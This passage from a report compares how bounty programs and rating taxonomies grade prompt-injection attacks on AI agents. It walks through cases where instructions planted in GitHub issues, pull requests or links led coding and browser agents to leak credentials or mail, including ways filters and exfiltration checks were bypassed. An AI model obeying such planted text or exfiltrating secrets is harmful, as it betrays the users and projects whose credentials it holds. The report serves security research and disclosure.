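If the agent is Claude Code running through Anthropic's Action, where it runs also matters. Because the key belongs to the small company, the researcher would struggle to show an effect on Anthropic's core assets, and the finding would probably be classed as non-core whatever its score. If Anthropic decided that the company should never have put the key in that job and only added a warning to its own documentation, the award could be $100. According to Tenable's *TRA-2026-27* (2026), Anthropic rated an earlier flaw in its Action, which exposed a job's secrets, as Low in February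 2026.

For a Copilot agent, GitHub considers whose secret it was. The October 2026 copy of its Actions rules describes a job as "a single trust domain". GitHub reasons that any step able to run code in the job can already read the job's secrets, so an attack that only moves between steps gains nothing. This reasoning and the rule about steering an agent inside its own repository suggest that GitHub would reject the report.

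A researcher could object that the stranger controlled no step in the job and had only written an issue, yet the agent gave them a key they had no other way to read. On this view, the boundary around the job did fail, because the secret left it. GitHub's examples of such a failure mostly involve getting into other jobs, repositories or machines, and none describes a job's own secret reaching a stranger. The outcome might also depend on how the key got out. An agent that sent it to the stranger's server would arguably have reached a network resource outside its assignment, while one that posted it in the project's own comments might not have.

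The table shows how the result changes if the stranger obtains something else.

| What the agent reveals | Anthropic, if the agent is Claude Code | GitHub, if the agent is Copilot's |
|---|---|---|
| The key from its own job | Probably non-core | Probably ineligible |
| The same key, but only in a build log | Probably non-core | Low at best: $250, or $1,000 for a VIP |
| Sensitive private content from another repository | Probably non-core, unless it affects a core asset | High: $5,000, or $20,000 for a VIP |
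| Another customer's data from the Actions service | Perhaps $100, if GitHub makes the fix | Critical: $10,000, or $30,000 and up for a VIP |
| A credential that opens one of Anthropic's core systems | Core | Depends on whether the agent crossed its boundary |

GitHub's boundary is easier to test than Anthropic's because a researcher can set up two repositories, assign the agent to one and show that it read the other, without accessing anyone else's data. A May 2026 copy of GitHub's *Ineligible submissions* already required a concrete security impact from prompt injections but didn't yet include the rules on the coding agent's repository or on single trust domains. The added rules make it clearer what researchers need to demonstrate, but they also exclude more findings.

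Grading by location makes sense when the location limits the damage. An automated job usually runs on a temporary machine with access to one project, so a flaw there should harm fewer people than a flaw in a service that holds every customer's data. The company that makes the agent also can't fix each customer's pipeline setup.

However, the location of a flaw is a poor guide to harm when the job holds a valuable key. If the small company's software runs on a million computers, a stranger with its publishing key could send malicious code to all of them. Severity depends on whether the flaw affects Anthropic's core assets under Anthropic's Actions rule, and on whether the agent left its repository under GitHub's rule. Neither rule accounts for how many people rely on the software that the key protects.

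## How do shared severity taxonomies rate agent actions?

Anthropic and GitHub grade a flaw partly by where it sits in their own systems, so their grades mean little for another company's product. A shared taxonomy lists common flaws with a suggested grade for each, and any company can adopt it. Bugcrowd released its Vulnerability Rating Taxonomy at the beginning of 2016 and opened it to outside contributors in April 2017. Its grades depend mainly on the type of flaw. This works when flaws of one type usually do similar damage, but the damage a hijacked agent can do depends on what its tools allow.

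### How the taxonomy sets a baseline

The taxonomy has up to three levels, according to the copy of its documentation in ecosyste.ms' *vulnerability-rating-taxonomy*. A category, such as "Server-Side Injection", covers a class of flaws. A subcategory covers one kind of flaw, such as SQL injection, in which an attacker inserts commands into a database query. A variant covers a particular case, such as "blind" SQL injection, where the attacker can't see the query's results directly. The most specific entry has a priority from P1 to P5, which Bugcrowd equates with Critical, High, Medium, Low and Informational.

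Bugcrowd marks an entry "Varies" when its severity depends too much on context for a single rating. Its example is the insecure direct object reference, in which someone opens another person's record by changing an identifier in a request. Valid reports of this flaw range from P4 to P1, depending on what the attacker can do with the record.

To set a baseline, Bugcrowd's engineers start with the industry's usual view of a flaw, then consider how often companies accept reports of it, what priority it gets on average and how often companies exclude it. The baseline therefore partly reflects what companies have been willing to accept, and it may fall if many exclude a flaw that is still just as dangerous. New types of flaw have little such history, so Bugcrowd can't have had much for hijacked agents when it first rated them in 2023.

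Anyone can propose a change to Bugcrowd's *vulnerability rating taxonomy* by opening a GitHub issue in its public repository. Contributors may submit small changes directly, such as a new variant, but Bugcrowd wants to discuss large ones first. It tries to answer new issues within five business days. Several Bugcrowd employees meet every week to consider proposals, and they make a change once they agree on it.

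### The AI entries since 2023

Version 1.12, dated 18 December 2023, added the taxonomy's first AI security category, with four entries for large language models. Bugcrowd aligned them with the Top 10 for Large Language Model Applications, a list of risks from the security non-profit OWASP. Bugcrowd credited Ads Dawson, an engineer at the AI company Cohere who worked on the OWASP list, with inspiring the update.

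The entry closest to an unauthorized action was "Excessive Agency/Permission Manipulation", rated P2. It covered models with more functions, permissions or autonomy than intended, which an attacker could manipulate into revealing sensitive data or doing other unexpected tasks. The other three entries were rated P1: prompt injection, training data poisoning, and "LLM Output Handling", where other software accepts a model's output without checking it.

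Bugcrowd's definition of prompt injection included jailbreaks through role-play, so getting a chatbot to play a rule-breaking character had a P1 baseline, but a stranger's misuse of an agent's excessive permissions could be rated P2.

The taxonomy also assigns CVSS settings to its entries, and those settings conflict with the priorities. The next table shows the scores that the CVSS 3.1 formula gives for the settings in Bugcrowd (2023), the change that added the AI entries.

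| Entry in version 1.12 | Bugcrowd's priority | CVSS score from Bugcrowd's settings |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | P1 (Critical) | 8.8 (High) |
| LLM output handling | P1 (Critical) | 8.8 (High) |
| Training data poisoning | P1 (Critical) | 8.5 (High) |
| Excessive agency | P2 (High) | 9.0 (Critical) |

Excessive agency was the only entry below P1 and the only one with a Critical CVSS score. The same calculation as for EchoLeak gives:

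- prompt injection: (5.269 + 2.835) × 1.08 = 8.752, which gives 8.8
- excessive agency: (6.048 + 2.268) × 1.08 = 8.981, which gives 9.0

Excessive agency has the higher impact because Bugcrowd assumed the attacker could read, change and block everything. Its exploitability is lower because Bugcrowd also assumed the attacker already had an ordinary account. That second assumption doesn't fit the calendar attack, since the stranger needs no account on the victim's assistant. Without that assumption, the score rises to 9.6.

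Bugcrowd didn't explain in its announcement why it ranked excessive agency below prompt injection. Perhaps it saw excessive permissions as a weakness that an attacker can exploit only through another flaw, and prompt injection as the attack itself. But an injection into a chatbot with no tools can do little except change what the chatbot writes, so a P1 baseline for every injection overrates many of them.

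Bugcrowd later rewrote the category. The changelog shows no change to the four entries up to version 1.15.1, dated 11 March 2025. By version 1.17, which Bugcrowd's *Changelogs* (2026) dates to 21 August 2025, Bugcrowd had removed excessive agency. docs.rs' *bugcrowd-vrt 1.17.0*, a copy of the taxonomy packaged for programmers, has 19 entries in the AI security category. Bugcrowd probably made the change in version 1.16, because the summary of version 1.17 in Bugcrowd's *VRT Update (1.17)* mentions only cloud and server flaws.

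| What goes wrong | Version 1.12, December 2023 | Version 1.17, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | P1 | P2, for leaking the system prompt only |
| Excessive agency | P2 | No entry |
| Misuse of the agent's tools | P2, as excessive agency | No entry |
| Code runs on the host | P1, if it results from model output | P1 for the full system, P2 inside a sandbox |
| Model output runs a script in a web page | P1 | P3 |
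| Model output adds formatting or links to a page | P1 | P4 |
| Personal data leaks to another customer | Varies, outside the AI category | P1 |
| The model gives false information | No separate entry | P4 |

The only remaining variant of prompt injection is leaking the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to a model, so the subcategory has no baseline severity for an injection that makes an agent act.

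The entries for code execution are more useful than the single P1 they replaced because they distinguish how much access the attacker gains. Code confined to a sandbox rates one level below code that controls the whole system. These entries provide a baseline rating for a coding agent that runs an attacker's program, but the taxonomy has no baseline for an agent that sends an attacker's email.

The priorities in version 1.17 are probably still current, because Bugcrowd hasn't reported any AI changes since. Version 1.18 (9 March 2026) concerned CVSS, and the additions listed in Bugcrowd's *VRT Update (1.19.1)*, from mid-2026, are for company networks and servers.

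Bugcrowd probably still considers excessive agency a problem, even though it dropped the term from its taxonomy. An August 2026 copy of its glossary lists it as an AI security issue, and OWASP's 2026 list, as described by Akamai, puts excessive functionality, permissions and autonomy third. Excessive agency is a cause, while many of the 1.17 entries describe results, such as a leaked key or running code. Bugcrowd may have wanted researchers to report what the attacker achieved. If so, the taxonomy still lacks entries for results such as a message sent or a purchase made without permission.

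The taxonomy already has entries for unauthorized or unintended actions by other technologies. Version 1.15 rates the unauthorized transfer of funds by a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain, as P1. Version 1.17 rates unintended acceleration or braking in a car as P3. An agent that a stranger tricks into paying an invoice also moves money without authorization, but no AI entry covers this case.

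### The calendar attack under two versions

The next table applies both versions of the taxonomy to the invented home assistant. The matches are inferences, and a company using the taxonomy could choose different ones.

| Attack | Version 1.12 | Version 1.17 |
|---|---|---|
| A: the door opens | P1 as prompt injection, or P2 as excessive agency | No AI entry, perhaps "Varies" in another category |
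| B: a mail summary goes to the stranger | P1 as prompt injection, or P2 as excessive agency | P1 if it counts as a leak between customers, otherwise "Varies" |
| C: the answer is misleading | P1 as prompt injection | P4 as false information |

Under version 1.12, all three attacks could be rated P1 because they use the same technique. A researcher who had only made the assistant misreport an appointment could claim the same baseline rating as one who had opened the front door.

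Version 1.17 of Bugcrowd's taxonomy separates leaked mail from a wrong answer, but it has no clear place for an assistant unlocking a door without authorization. Two entries outside the AI category might fit: privilege escalation and "Bypass of physical access control", which Bugcrowd added in version 1.13. The announcement of version 1.14 defined privilege escalation as gaining access to protected resources, including to "perform unauthorized actions". The company could reply that the assistant gained no new access, since it already had permission to operate the lock. Both entries are marked "Varies", so neither sets a fixed grade.

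Version B is easier to classify, although the AI entry for personal data covers leaks between tenants (customers whose data a service must keep separate), and the stranger might not be a customer. A strict reader would use the older general entry for leaked personal data, whose severity rating varies. If the mail summary contained a password or an access key, "Key Leak" might apply, which is rated P1 regardless of who receives it.

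Only version C has a fairly obvious entry. Google and Microsoft would probably exclude version C as a content issue, so even P4 is better for the researcher. But the entry covers wrong factual data and doesn't distinguish a model's own mistake from a false answer that a stranger planted.

Reviewers can also reach very different baselines for the same attack, depending on whether they rate its mechanism or its result. EchoLeak took data out of Copilot through an image that loaded automatically. A reviewer might rate it P4 by using the entry for injected formatting, or P1, which matches Microsoft's Critical grade, based on the stolen data.

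### A dispute over changing harmless data

The taxonomy's entries for insecure direct object references have also had trouble separating trivial actions from serious ones. In version 1.11, released in November 2023, Bugcrowd added five variants of the flaw. The lowest-rated, P5, covered reading, editing or deleting information that wasn't sensitive. On 16 February 2024, GitHub user georgedevasia0 opened issue 406 in Bugcrowd's *Issues*, asking for a P4 rating when an attacker could edit such information.

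The request separated two acts that Bugcrowd had rated together. Reading someone else's harmless record does little damage, perhaps none. Editing it interferes with that person's property even if the content isn't secret, for example by rewriting the description of their public photo album. The argument for leaving such edits at P5 is that a flaw allowing them rarely hurts anyone, and a higher rating would encourage many reports of trivial edits.

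Bugcrowd changed the wording in version 1.15 (12 February 2025), almost a year after the request. The P5 entry now covers only viewing non-sensitive information. The changelog doesn't explain the change or mention the issue, so the request may not have prompted it. Bugcrowd did not add the P4 entry the user had asked for, so these variants no longer include a baseline for editing harmless data, which previously had a low one.

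| Variant since version 1.15 | Priority |
|---|---|
| View and modify sensitive information, with identifiers an attacker can count through | P1 |
| Modify sensitive information, with such identifiers | P2 |
| View sensitive information, with such identifiers | P3 |
| View or modify sensitive information, with long random identifiers | P4 |
| View non-sensitive information | P5 |

Agents raise the same question when they make small changes. A hijacked assistant that turns off a lamp has changed something, but nothing sensitive. Unlike Google's table, GitHub's guidelines separate such changes from dangerous ones.

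Bugcrowd could copy this scale for agents, with one variant for each combination of action and sensitivity. Version A would probably count as modifying something sensitive, at P2, and version B as viewing something sensitive, at P3. This would rank version A above version B, as Google does in its flagship products. But the AI category rates a leak of personal data between customers as P1, two levels above viewing sensitive information by counting through identifiers. Both flaws can expose one customer's records to another, and it isn't obvious why the leak should be rated so much worse when a model is responsible.

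The ladder also accounts for difficulty. Long random identifiers lower the rating to P4 because an attacker can't simply try the next number. For a hijacked agent, the equivalent would be an attack that rarely works. Accounting for this would tie severity to a success rate, which would bring the same measurement problems as OpenAI's 50% threshold.

### 0DIN's price for each boundary

Mozilla's 0DIN prices many flaws by the security boundary that the attacker crosses. A June 2026 copy of its scope rules has four reward levels, starting at $500 and rising to $2,500 for medium, $5,000 for high and $15,000 for severe findings. 0DIN lists these boundaries for models:

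| Boundary | What the attacker does | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and layers disclosure | Extracts or deduces the model's learned parameters and design | $15,000 |
| Content manipulation | Puts harmful or misleading material into what the model reads or writes | $5,000 |
| Interpreter jailbreak | Uses the model's ability to run code or call tools to escape its sandbox | $2,500 |
| Guardrail jailbreak | Gets the model to produce restricted content | $500 to $1,000 |
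| Prompt extraction | Gets the model to reveal its system prompt | $100 |

Misusing an agent's tools to break out of a sandbox earns half as much as planting misleading content. The definition of content manipulation is broad enough to cover all three versions of the calendar attack, since each begins with an invitation containing the stranger's text. On that reading, the versions involving the door, the mail summary and the wrong answer would each earn $5,000.

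0DIN would more likely place versions A and B in its separate class for applications, where a temporary change to private data rates Low. If 0DIN considered an unlocked door a similar temporary change, the finder might earn less for it than for a misleading answer.

0DIN's list ranks model theft far above an agent's misuse of tools. Bugcrowd also rates model extraction P1, its highest severity. Google instead ranks tool misuse above model theft. Model theft mainly hurts the company that built the model, while tool misuse hurts a user, though stolen weights could also help someone remove a model's safeguards.

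Bugcrowd and 0DIN disagree most sharply about leaked system prompts. Bugcrowd rates them P2 (High) by default. 0DIN prices them at $100 but marks prompt extraction "N/A" for every model it lists, so even that amount seems to be unavailable. A leak matters if the prompt contains passwords or hidden business rules, but often it contains ordinary instructions that the developer would not mind publishing. Neither the default rating nor the price depends on the prompt's contents.

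Boundaries make reports easier to judge because a reviewer can usually establish whether code got out of a sandbox, while people may disagree for weeks about how much harm a message did. GitHub uses a boundary around the repository for the same purpose. But a fixed payment for crossing a boundary doesn't reflect what the agent can reach on the other side. Under 0DIN's list, an escape is worth $2,500 whether the agent gets into an empty test machine or a computer that controls a factory.

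### When does the type of flaw predict the harm?

Bugcrowd argues that clear baseline ratings for each type of flaw make grading faster and help researchers see which flaws deserve their time and when extra proof of exploitation could change a rating. Rating by type also helps a program that receives hundreds of reports decide which to read first, and it gives companies a common vocabulary. In Computer Weekly's *A vulnerability rating taxonomy for LLMs*, Bugcrowd founder Casey Ellis described the AI entries as a way to simplify conversations about scope and impact.

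The advantages of a shared taxonomy depend on vulnerability types that predict harm. SQL injection usually exposes or damages a database, so a reviewer can roughly predict the harm from the name. "Prompt injection" only describes how the attacker got in. The harm depends on what the company or user connected to the model, so adding a tool changes the severity of the same injection. A malicious calendar invitation is a nuisance if the assistant can only read a calendar, but a burglary risk if the assistant controls a lock.

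In Microsoft's AI severity classification, by contrast, the grade for inference manipulation "depends on the resulting security impact". That avoids a misleading baseline but leaves more to reviewers' judgment, and the payment in Microsoft's reward table still depends on the type. Bugcrowd's variants for object references suggest a compromise, since Bugcrowd sorts them first by type and then by what the attacker can do. To cover agents this way, the taxonomy would need entries for the main kinds of action, and people would still disagree about borderline cases such as the lamp.

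Chains of small flaws are also hard to rate by type. Bugcrowd warns researchers not to dismiss its P4 and P5 flaws, because attackers have combined two or three of them into serious attacks. An agent can do some of that combining itself. Injected formatting is rated P4 on its own, but an agent with access to private mail might use it to leak that mail.

### Who uses the taxonomy, and who can overrule it

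Bugcrowd lets companies adjust the priorities in their programs to suit their business needs and risk tolerance. A researcher can submit a flaw that the taxonomy rates low and argue that its impact is greater. Since November 2025, a researcher may have two formal requests for a reply open at once, but a request expires after 10 business days if nobody answers.

OpenAI has the clearest link to the taxonomy of any AI developer, because its 2024 security rules used Bugcrowd's priorities as a starting point. Bugcrowd said in 2023 that it had worked with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but that doesn't show that Anthropic or Google graded flaws by its taxonomy. Google and Microsoft rate flaws with their own tables, and GitHub uses its own guidelines. A Bugcrowd baseline rating therefore doesn't apply in most of the programs where researchers report hijacked agents.

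0DIN differs because Mozilla sets prices for flaws in other companies' products. Its June 2026 list names 41 models and products from 14 developers, including Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's agent for the Chrome browser. Mozilla can pay for a flaw in that agent, but only Anthropic can fix it, and Anthropic may grade it under its own rules.

According to Bugcrowd's *VRT Update (1.18)*, customers who opt in now receive suggested CVSS settings based on the taxonomy, which gives the type of flaw more influence over the score. The suggestions save work when the taxonomy entry fits. If a reviewer files a flaw under the wrong entry, the suggested score will start from that entry's assumptions about who can attack and what they can damage. A company might then take agreement between the taxonomy's priority rating and the CVSS score as confirmation, although both came from the same choice of entry.

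## Why did one kind of attack earn three different grades?

Bugcrowd's taxonomy can give the same attack different baseline ratings, depending on which entry a reviewer chooses. Three companies differed even more in a case that became public in April 2026. Researchers showed that text planted in a GitHub project could make coding agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub reveal the project's secrets. Anthropic rated its flaw Critical and paid $100. Google paid a reported $1,337. GitHub first closed the report as a known issue and later paid $500.

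### What the agents revealed

Security researcher Aonan Guan found the problem in Anthropic's agent, then tested the other two with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (Guan, 2026) traces all three attacks to one design. The agents run as automated jobs on GitHub, and these jobs read text that strangers can write while holding credentials that strangers should not see, such as the key the project uses to pay for the AI model.

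The attacker planted text in an issue or a pull request (a proposed change to a project's code). The agent treated the text as part of its task, ran commands, and put the credentials somewhere on GitHub where the attacker could read them, so the attacker didn't need a server to receive them.

Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, which checks pull requests for security flaws, posted the stolen credentials in a comment as if they were a finding. Google's Gemini CLI Action, which responds to issues, published its own key in a public comment.

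GitHub had given its Copilot agent more protection, with a filter to keep credentials away from the agent's commands, a scanner that looked for secrets in its changes, and a firewall. Guan got past all of them, but a member of the project first had to assign the issue to Copilot. That person would have seen only a harmless request, because GitHub's normal view of the issue did not display the instructions.

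### Three timelines

Guan reported the first flaw to Anthropic in October 2025. Anthropic asked whether the attack could also steal more sensitive data, such as GitHub access tokens, and it could. In November, Anthropic raised the CVSS score from 9.3 to 9.4 and paid the $100, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties*. It also blocked the command Guan had used and added security advice to its documentation. Guan quotes Anthropic as replying that the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection".

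Google accepted the Gemini report. Guan says Google paid $1,337, though The Next Web called the payment undisclosed. Guan told SecurityWeek, in *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, that Google responded by adding protective instructions to the agent's system prompt but left the agent's tools unchanged.

GitHub closed the Copilot report as Informative, saying that the problem was a known issue without significant security risk and that its staff could not reproduce it. Those reasons are consistent only if GitHub knew about the general weakness but had not seen this use of it. Guan replied with evidence from Copilot's code that GitHub had built the filter to withhold exactly these credentials. GitHub reopened the report and paid $500 in March 2026. It still described the exposure as a "previously identified architectural limitation", but said it was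 exploring further restrictions and thanked Guan for a report that had "sparked some great internal discussions".

| Company | Severity | Response | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | CVSS 9.3, raised to 9.4 (Critical) | Blocked one command and added security advice | $100 |
| Google | None reported | Added protective instructions for the model | $1,337 |
| GitHub | Informative at first, then no reported tier | Called it a known limitation and explored further restrictions | $500 |

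Only Anthropic's result is a severity score. Google's is an amount of money, and GitHub's "Informative" is a label for closing a report. GitHub also paid $500, which it described as a thank-you. That amount doesn't match a severity tier, since even a Low flaw earned at least $617 under the ranges GitHub used until July 2026.

None of the companies had issued a CVE or a public advisory when The Next Web reported the case. According to eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026*, Anthropic did assign a CVE to a later flaw in Claude Code that also let an attacker steal credentials through prompt injection.

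### Did Anthropic's $100 rule exist in 2025?

Anthropic's payment is the hardest to explain because the company itself had scored the flaw 9.4 out of 10. Its bounty rules of 7 May 2026 label most GitHub Action flaws as non-core and award $100 for reports that lead to a documentation update. These terms would explain a low reward.

However, Anthropic published those rules about six months after it paid Guan. Under their closing clause, a flaw reported before a policy change is still covered by the policy in effect at the time, so the May rules did not govern his report.

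The final public rules of the disclosure program that Anthropic retired on the same day listed no rewards and did not divide assets into core and non-core. They covered internet-facing systems that Anthropic owned or controlled, so a tool running inside a customer's GitHub project might not have qualified. Anthropic still paid Guan, so it may already have been running a paid program under unpublished rules, or it may have made an exception.

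Equivalent terms may therefore have applied in 2025, but no public document confirms it. The evidence is circumstantial. The sum exactly matches the later documentation award, and Anthropic did update its documentation. In February 2026, three months before the new rules, Anthropic also gave a Low rating to another leak of secrets through one of its Actions.

If a non-core rule did apply, it would probably have covered Guan's finding, because the stolen credentials belonged to the customer and he did not show a way into Anthropic's own systems. That would explain why the reward was small, but not why it was $100.

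A documentation rule would explain the exact amount, and Anthropic's reply supports that explanation. If the company never meant the tool to withstand planted instructions, the main remedy is to warn customers not to use it on text from strangers. But Anthropic also blocked a command in the tool, so documentation was only part of the remedy. And a tool that reviews other people's code changes will often process text from strangers.

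Guan considers the block too narrow, because other commands could expose the same credentials. He recommends allowing an agent only the tools its job requires. He told SecurityWeek that the attack still worked in principle, though he had not attempted a full bypass after the change.

### Who could have carried out the attack?

Restrictions on the attacker might also explain the low payments. By default, GitHub withholds secrets from jobs started by a pull request from a fork, a separate copy of a project. Strangers normally propose changes from forks, so an outsider could steal credentials through Anthropic's tool only if the project had changed that default. Guan acknowledges this but points out that some projects do change it.

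The default applies to pull requests, but the attack on Gemini used an issue and its comments. The attack on Copilot also used an issue, but a project member had to assign it to the agent.

The payments happen to follow the same order. Google paid the most for the attack with the fewest obstacles, GitHub paid less for one that needed a victim's help, and Anthropic paid the least for one that needed an unusual setting. This is weak evidence, because three payments have only six possible orders and each company set its amount separately.

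If the restrictions had strongly influenced Anthropic's grade, they should have lowered the severity score too, since CVSS has settings for them. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-48540 · Github Actions · Anthropics/Claude-Code-Action* (2026) lists a flaw in another Anthropic Action that could let a malicious pull request expose a job's secrets once a privileged user started the agent. The flaw scores 5.3 (Medium) under CVSS 4.0, partly because the attack depends on particular conditions and the attacker needs some privileges. The damage to the Action itself is also rated low, so the conditions account for only part of the difference from 9.4.

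Attackers do find projects with permissive settings. In February 2026, attackers planted instructions in the title of an issue for Cline, a coding agent whose developers used Anthropic's Action to sort new issues. They stole a publishing credential and released a false version of Cline, which installed another AI agent on about 4,000 developers' systems in eight hours, according to The Next Web's *A single GitHub issue could have hijacked Anthropic’s own Claude Code action*. Later that month, an automated attacker tried to plant instructions for a Claude-based code reviewer, and Claude refused to follow them. The restrictions reduce the number of projects at risk but do little to limit the damage in an exposed project.

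### What is a report worth to the company?

Perhaps the companies based their payments on how much they learned from a report, regardless of how much harm the attack could do. GitHub said it already knew about the limitation, so it learned less from Guan's report than it would have from a report of an unknown flaw, though the credentials were just as exposed whether or not GitHub knew. Anthropic also seems to have known that its tool could not resist planted instructions.

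The reports may have lost further value because the flaw had no clean fix. Anthropic blocked one command, and Google added instructions that a model may ignore. Neither change removed the cause, which is that the same job has access to secrets and reads text from strangers. OpenAI excludes most jailbreaks because they are similarly hard to fix.

The Copilot attack took the most work, since Guan had to study Copilot's code and get past three extra safeguards. It earned less than half as much as the Gemini attack, so effort does not explain the payments. Google's payment for the Gemini attack was well below the base reward of up to $10,000 that its AI program offers for stolen data in its least important products. Guan reported the flaw to Google's Vulnerability Reward Program, but he does not say which of its reward tables applied or why Google chose the amount.

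This explanation best fits the three payments together, but it is also the hardest to test. A company can value a report at almost any amount, and none of the three companies explained how it reached its figure.

### A lower score and a larger payment

Another report to Anthropic, made three months after Guan's, allows a comparison within one company. *Poisoning Claude Code* (RyotaK, 2026) describes flaws in the Claude Code Action, a more general tool than the one Guan attacked. Customers use it to sort issues, review code and write changes.

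The Action was supposed to respond only to people allowed to change the project, but it also accepted any GitHub App, a type of automated account, on the assumption that only a project's administrators would install one. Anyone can register a GitHub App and use it to open an issue in a public project. RyotaK, who works for the security firm GMO Flatt Security, opened an issue this way and planted text in it that made Claude reveal credentials. An attacker could exchange those credentials for permission to change the project's code.

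Anthropic used the same arrangement in the project where it develops the Action. An attacker could have inserted malicious code there that would have reached every project using the Action.

RyotaK reported the faulty check on 12 January 2026, and Anthropic fixed it four days later. On 17 January he reported a related problem. An example configuration from Anthropic, which many projects had copied, let anyone start the agent. Several rounds of repairs and new bypasses followed between February and April. Anthropic stopped publishing the agent's task summaries by default, removed credentials from the programs that Claude Code starts, and made the Action ignore issues edited after the job began.

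Anthropic rated these flaws 7.8 (High) and paid $3,800 plus a $1,000 bonus for the bypasses. RyotaK still argued that researchers have too little incentive to look for flaws that spread through shared software.

| | Guan's report | RyotaK's reports |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to Anthropic | October 2025 | January 2026 |
| Severity score | 9.4 (Critical) | 7.8 (High) |
| Payment | $100 | $4,800 |
| Credentials at risk | Those of customers using the tool | Those of customers and of Anthropic's own projects |
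| Cause | The agent read strangers' text while holding secrets | A faulty permission check and an unsafe example configuration |
| Main repair | One blocked command and a warning | A corrected check, then several further changes |

Anthropic paid 48 times as much for the flaws it scored as less severe, or 38 times as much without the bonus. So a higher severity score does not guarantee a larger payment, even within a single program.

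The payments may still have reflected potential harm that the scores left out. RyotaK's attack could have spread from Anthropic's project to thousands of others, while Guan's would have exposed one project at a time. A CVSS score describes a flaw's technical effects, not how many people rely on the affected software. On this view, Anthropic paid more for the attack that could do more damage, and the 7.8 score understated that damage. The larger payment also fits the other explanations, because RyotaK's attack reached Anthropic's own assets and revealed a specific error that engineers could correct.

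Two cases are not enough to separate these explanations, because RyotaK's reports differed from Guan's in all of these respects. Isolating the effect of the affected asset, for example, would require two otherwise similar reports, only one of which described an attack that reached Anthropic's own systems. Anthropic may also have changed its unpublished rules between November 2025 and the later payment.

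The size of the gap is also uncertain. RyotaK's score comes from CVSS 4.0, but Guan does not say which version he used. The sandbox flaw in Claude Code had very different scores under two versions, so part of the difference between 9.4 and 7.8 could come from the formula. RyotaK's payment also covered several flaws and months of follow-up work, and he does not say how much of the $3,800 was for each.

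The cases also don't show how often Anthropic's scores and payments diverge. Researchers are more likely to write about a surprising reward than an ordinary one, and a Critical score with a $100 payment is surprising. Sood reports in *Claude Code Action Bug* that Anthropic rated a later flaw in the Claude Code Action 7.5, so RyotaK's score is not unusual for that product. Finding out whether his payment was unusual would require the scores and payments for many reports, including those whose finders had no complaints.

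## What do researchers and programs disagree about when an agent is hijacked?

The public sees only some disputes over bounty decisions, just as it sees only some payments. A researcher who accepts a decision has little reason to write about it, and most settled reports stay private. One exception is Microsoft's published account of a flaw in the Claude Code Action, the tool that RyotaK attacked. Microsoft told Anthropic on 29 April 2026 that the Action could expose a job's secrets, and Anthropic released a mitigation on 5 May. The account mentions no disagreement.

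Complaints about grading predate AI agents. Piao and colleagues reviewed earlier research on bug hunters and found that delayed responses, limited feedback and disputes over severity were consistently reported as sources of frustration. That research covers bounties in general, and it doesn't show what share of reports end in a dispute or whether reports about agents do so more often.

Several of the firms that publicized the disputes over agents sell browser or AI security, and the companies they criticized have products to protect. A company's later actions, such as reopening a report or changing its product, are therefore usually better evidence than what either side told the press.

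### Did the report show any harm?

On 27 August 2025, the browser security firm LayerX sent Perplexity a report about Comet, Perplexity's web browser with a built-in AI agent. Users can connect Comet to their email and calendar. LayerX found that a link could contain instructions for the agent, and one click on it made the agent collect the user's messages or appointments and send them to an attacker. Perplexity had a safeguard against sending out sensitive data, but it failed if the agent encoded the data first. According to LayerX, Perplexity replied that it could not identify any security impact and marked the report Not Applicable.

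Perplexity gave TIME a different account. A spokesperson said that LayerX had worded its report poorly and had not responded to requests for clarification, and that Perplexity later found the problem independently and patched it.

Both accounts may be accurate, but "Not Applicable" is an odd label for a report that the company could not follow. Under HackerOne's procedure, for example, staff would keep such a report open and ask for more information. Perplexity's patch is also good evidence that the attack had a security impact.

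The rules of other programs support LayerX on that point. The attack resembles Reprompt, a one-click method of stealing data from Copilot, which would be Important under Microsoft's classification. Google would count it as exfiltration. But outsiders would have to read the original report and the messages that followed to judge whether LayerX explained the harm clearly enough.

### Flaw or configuration

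In *Anthropic Claude Code Action Runner Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026), the security company Tenable reports that the Claude Code Action loaded settings it should not have trusted. When the Action handled a change that a stranger had proposed, it worked on the stranger's copy of the project and loaded the settings in that copy. It then automatically started any MCP servers (the programs that give an agent its tools) listed in those settings. Once a privileged user set the agent to work, the stranger could run a program of their choice with access to all the job's secrets, without having to fool the model.

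| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 February | Tenable reports the flaw to Anthropic |
| 13 February | An automated HackerOne reply closes the report as informative, calling the problem a configuration issue. Tenable objects, and Anthropic reopens the report with a Low rating |
| 14 February | Tenable asks for details of the severity assessment |
| 22 February | Anthropic raises the severity to Medium |
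| 16 March | Tenable asks for another severity review |
| 24 March | Anthropic keeps the Medium rating and confirms that it has released a fix |

The automated reply is hard to defend. A configuration issue normally means that a customer chose an unsafe setting, but here Anthropic's own code turned on every MCP server in the project, whatever the customer wanted. Microsoft's exclusion for agents that customers design insecurely would not have applied either. Anthropic also fixed the problem in the Action itself, in version 1.0.78, which suggests that the Action was at fault.

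One mistake does not show how often HackerOne's automated checks are wrong. Anthropic reopened this report the same day Tenable objected. A newcomer who received the same reply might have taken it as final, and the public would not have heard about the flaw.

The argument over severity is closer. CVSS 3.1 gives the flaw 6.5 (Medium) if the scorer counts only the stolen secrets and treats starting the agent as an action by the victim. This is the same calculation as for the small company's publishing key. If the scorer also counts the changes that the attacker could make with those secrets, the result is higher:

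- 5.177 + 2.835 = 8.012, which gives 8.1 (High)

In its 14 February question, Tenable contrasted High with Low, so it probably had the second reading in mind. Anthropic's Medium rating matches the first. The Positive Technologies entry that scored a flaw in an Anthropic Action at 5.3 seems to describe the same problem and also supports Medium. But stolen secrets matter mostly because of what they give access to, and a score based only on the theft leaves that out.

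### What a user accepts by approving a tool

In the Tenable case, the customer had not chosen the dangerous setting. LayerX's next dispute concerned users who had.

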